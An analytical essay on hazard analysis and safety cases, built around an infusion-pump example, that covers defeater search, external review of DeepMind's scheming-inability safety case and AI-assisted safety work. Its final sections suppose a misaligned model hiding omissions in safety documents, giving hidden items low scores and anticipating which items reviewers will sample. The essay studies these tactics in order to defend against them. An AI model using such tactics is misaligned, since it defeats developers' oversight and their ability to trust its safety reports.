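This "completeness by construction", as the paper calls it, applies only to the slots. The model writes the lists of losses, hazards and controllers freely. If it omits the nurse, who can silence the alarm, change the dose and restart the pump, the software does not create the 12 slots for those three actions. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Much of that range may reflect differences between the systems, but the total also depends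 on how many controllers and actions the model listed at the start.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly confident that a safety case covers every significant risk. It describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects suggesting that an earlier analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for a small effort, although the estimate relies on hindsight and includes no rate for what the method missed. A systematic method may well be necessary for a credible claim of completeness, but the pilot doesn't show that it is enough.

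### Searching for reasons to doubt

A team can also search for defeaters, the reasons to doubt a safety argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts them by target:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim may be false. The pump's alarm might take far longer than 30 seconds when the drug flows very slowly.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. All 200 tests might have used new tubing.
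- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is sound. The nurse might be in another room.

The team can look for each kind at every point in the argument. This works well for points already in the argument, but a missing hazard has no point of its own, so the team has to challenge the side-claim to find it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier statement of the method, also recommends counter-cases, in which someone argues for the opposite conclusion. A person trying to show that the pump is dangerous can start from any accident they can imagine, even if it isn't in the original argument.

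Under Assurance 2.0, a claim loses its support as soon as someone raises a doubt about it. The team then investigates, and may refute the doubt with a further argument, or confirm it and change the argument or the pump. If the flaw seems insignificant, the team may accept it as a residual doubt, but must show that the risk of having misjudged its significance is below a set threshold.

Bloomfield and Rushby also consider how residual doubts add up. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold on its own, so the team must deal with it before the case is final. Minor doubts are acceptable individually but could become serious together ("10 might be OK, but not 100"), so the team must keep their number and combined severity manageable. Negligible doubts can remain because they are trivial even in large numbers.

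The search ends when the team is confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby gives a more practical version: the assessors stop when they cannot imagine any new information that would change their minds. He presents this as a test of whether a belief is justified, because establishing that it is true would take omniscience. The rule is sensible, but a tired or inexperienced team will run out of objections sooner.

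So readers need to know who searched and how. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and draws up 16 things to record about a defeater, including how someone found it, that person's expertise, why the team accepted or dismissed it, what risk remains and what should prompt another look. If none of the pump's cards came from a nurse, a reviewer would know to ask one. The paper applies the cards to two systems and leaves user studies for later.

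Scores are less helpful than these records. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure of how many identified defeaters a team has resolved. A team that identifies eight and resolves them all scores eight out of eight. If it searches harder and finds two more that it can't resolve, its score drops to eight out of ten, although its analysis has improved.

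Omitting a hazard can also raise the calculated confidence in a safety case. Suppose a team is 95% confident that it has controlled each of the pump's three hazards and multiplies the figures together, giving 86%. If it deletes one hazard, the result rises to 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out this effect in their own calculation, but reply that the shortened argument would no longer prove its conclusion, so assessors must check the logic before they look at the number. That check works only if an assessor notices that the hazard is missing. In a note added in August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the calculation for general use because they had developed more precise methods.

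### Later incidents and independent challenge

Once a product is in use, its incidents are an outside test of the hazard list. Suppose hospitals report 20 incidents with the pump and engineers can match 18 of them to listed hazards. The list definitely omitted the hazards behind the other two. But 90% is the share of incidents matched, and common hazards cause most incidents, so a rare and lethal hazard could be missing from the list for years without affecting the figure.

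For the most serious failures, waiting for incidents is unworkable as well as unethical. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that passenger aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which would take around 115,000 years to demonstrate by testing alone. Engineers need far less testing if they already have good reason to believe the system has no critical faults, but that belief depends on the hazard analysis.

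Conditions can also change after release, for instance if the ward starts using a new drug. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls uncertainty about such outside factors "contextual doubt" and suggests monitoring the safety case while the system is in use. A new drug would then be a reason to re-examine the argument.

An independent team can challenge a safety case before anything goes wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six people, working about one day a week for three months, did this with a safety case for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the safety case, the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own objectives. The argument was that causing such harm would require both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the ability to act as stealthily as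 the most skilled humans.

The reviewers worked out their own routes to severe harm and compared them with DeepMind's list of threats. They then went through the argument element by element and recorded defeaters. They also built three counter-cases and looked for past events that contradicted the theory about stealth.

The reviewers found two counter-examples that they considered especially clear to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither case required anyone to hide anything. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike update caused an estimated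 $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone, and one valid counter-example is enough to cast doubt on the claim.

The review took about four person-months and raised substantial new concerns, so it was probably worth the effort. However, one cannot use the number of concerns it found to estimate how many remain.

### Language models that raise objections

A language model can also be used to challenge a safety case. CoDefeater (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) was an early test of this with GPT-3.5 and is now mainly of historical interest.

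*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) summarises a larger evaluation, in which three reviewers assessed 171 machine-written defeaters and eight practitioners used the tool while developing safety arguments. About 5% of the defeaters were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent, and about 52% stated concretely what was wrong, where and why. The practitioners added about 32% of the tool's suggestions to their own work.

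Rohlinger and colleagues reproduce one of the model's better objections, which was that the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect a dangerous loss of the particle beam. An engineer can act on this objection by asking for evidence that the monitor is reliable or by adding a second one.

People and the model also found different defeaters. In the user study, about 23% came only from people and about 30% only from the model. If these are shares of all the defeaters found, using either source alone would have missed roughly a quarter of them. Capture–recapture may not reliably estimate how many defeaters remain unknown, because people and the model examined the same arguments and could easily have missed the same hazards.

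Viger argues that mistakes are less dangerous when a model raises objections to a safety case than when it drafts one. An invented objection wastes engineers' time, whereas an invented safeguard could give them false confidence. This is a good reason to prefer models as critics, but a long list of answered objections can also create false confidence if the most important one was never raised. Viger proposes the tool as a supplement to people's own search for objections, and practitioners found it especially useful as a check after a first pass. This fits the evidence from breast screening that people should search before they see a machine's suggestions.

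*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes language-model approaches as promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. Current models are well ahead of those in these tests and may raise better objections. Better models would not solve the measurement problem, because experts often disagree about which objections are good and nobody has a full list of them.

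### Whether a drafted analysis includes the work

A safety case may be inadequate even if its list of hazards is complete. In a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf object to using generative AI for nuclear licensing documents. They argue that licensing exists to make those responsible for a reactor's risks understand and control them, and that the documents record this understanding. Engineers gain that understanding by working out what could go wrong and comparing possible designs.

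An engineer who traces how a blocked line in the pump could harm a patient may realise that the alarm depends on a single pressure sensor, and add a second one. If a model writes the same analysis after the design is finished, the text may be accurate, but nobody has done the thinking that would have led to the second sensor. A company could submit a faultless document and still have no one who can explain what to do when the alarm behaves unexpectedly.

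Guerra and Khlaaf also expect convincing text with subtle omissions to be hard to review, and think that checking it carefully could take longer than writing the document without AI. They support this partly with accuracy figures for models such as GPT-4o and a study in which early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%. Both are weak evidence about current models. Their argument about understanding would apply even to a model that made no mistakes.

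The tools' developers reply that experts remain in charge. Nuclear Engineering International, reporting on the US Department of Energy's trial with Everstar and Microsoft, summarises the principle as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". In that trial, the safety analysis already existed and the tool only converted its format.

This is a good answer for reformatting, because engineers probably learn little about a reactor by moving paragraphs from one regulator's format to another's, and the time saved could go into studying hazards. It is a weak answer when a model identifies the hazards or constructs the argument, because a person can validate a finished analysis without learning why the designers rejected the alternatives. Even if an expert reviewer understands the reactor very well, the people who will operate it may not.

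The objection also applies to safety cases written by people. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only rubber-stamp a decision, and safety engineers were complaining about "shelf-ware" in 2008. A company that pays a consultant to write its safety case can end up with the same lack of understanding. Language models make such safety cases cheaper and faster to produce, so they could become more common.

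Guerra and Khlaaf are therefore right about what a safety analysis is for, but their conclusion is too broad if it rules out every use of AI in preparing one. A regulator can test for the problem by asking the responsible engineers to explain, without the document in front of them, how a hazard arises, which other designs they considered and what evidence would make them shut the system down. If they can't answer, the analysis is inadequate, even if the document looks complete.

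### When AI developers assess their own models

A further problem for AI developers is that the model helping with safety work may be the one under assessment, or a closely related one. The reviewers of the Gemini safety case inferred that DeepMind's staff might use the model in AI research and safety work. The published case did not specify which teams would use it, for what purposes or under what oversight.

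The reviewers describe how a current model could weaken the developer's defences in ways a later model could exploit. A misaligned model might do this deliberately, but it could also happen because staff gradually rely too much on AI. Either could affect safety documents. If a model leaves a hazard out of one safety case and the developer uses that document as a template, the next safety case may omit it too.

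Developers can also extend conclusions to models that nobody has tested. According to the review's description of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next scheduled test have not reached the critical level either. The reviewers point out that DeepMind is meanwhile trying to improve some of the same underlying abilities to make the product more useful. They recommend that the safety case state which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

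Outside review of such documents is still new. The closest precedent the reviewers knew of was work on Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Feakins and colleagues argue that most safety cases for advanced AI come too late, since they justify releasing a finished model instead of guiding its development. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe largely because of decisions its designers made during development, and passing the final tests is only part of the argument that it is safe.

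Tetteh and colleagues had their hazard-analysis tool analyse its own design. It identified risks such as unlogged model calls and reports issued with unresolved errors. From an analysis of this kind, the team derived eight rules for governing the tool. The self-analysis touched on all eight when the tool ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, and on three when it ran on a weaker pair of models.

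The difference suggests that stronger models are better at this task. But the score of eight out of eight measures recall against a list produced by the same method, so a risk that the method overlooked could not lower it. The scoring also relied on matching words and phrases, and it agreed only modestly with a language model's judgments of the same material (a kappa of 0.39). The result is evidence that a tool can find many of its own weaknesses, but it does not show whether others remain.

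### Sampling when a drafter hides omissions

A misaligned model might leave things out on purpose. Random sampling still works in that case if there is a list to sample from, since the formula for an elusion sample does not assume that omissions are accidental. Suppose a model drafting the compliance mapping hides 600 good links among the 1,997,000 it excludes. A random sample of 10,000 excluded links has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 600, whichever links the model hid, because the model has no influence over which links the computer draws.

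Searching near misses offers no such protection. The model assigns the scores that define a near miss, so it could give the hidden links its lowest scores. A team could then check all 20,000 near misses and find none of the 600 hidden links.

Sampling protects the team only if the draft is frozen before the sample is drawn and the model can't predict which links will be sampled. Otherwise, the model could restore only the missing links that the expert is about to check. The team also needs to build the list of possible links from the original files, because the model could leave a test report out of any index it compiled.

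The expert also has to judge each link using the original evidence, because a misleading summary by the model could persuade the expert to reject a good link. Having the same model judge the links would be worse. If the expert recognised only half of the hidden links, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 95% to about 78%. If the model could work out which links the expert would fail to recognise and hid only those, the chance of finding one would be zero.

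An AI developer could use the same approach on its test records. Suppose a model reads 40,000 transcripts of safety tests, flags 1,000 as worrying and drafts a risk report from them. A person could then read 300 of the other 39,000, chosen at random. If none of the 300 was worrying, the developer could be 95% confident that the model had missed at most about 390 worrying transcripts. This check could not reveal a dangerous behaviour that no test provoked, because the behaviour would not appear in any transcript.
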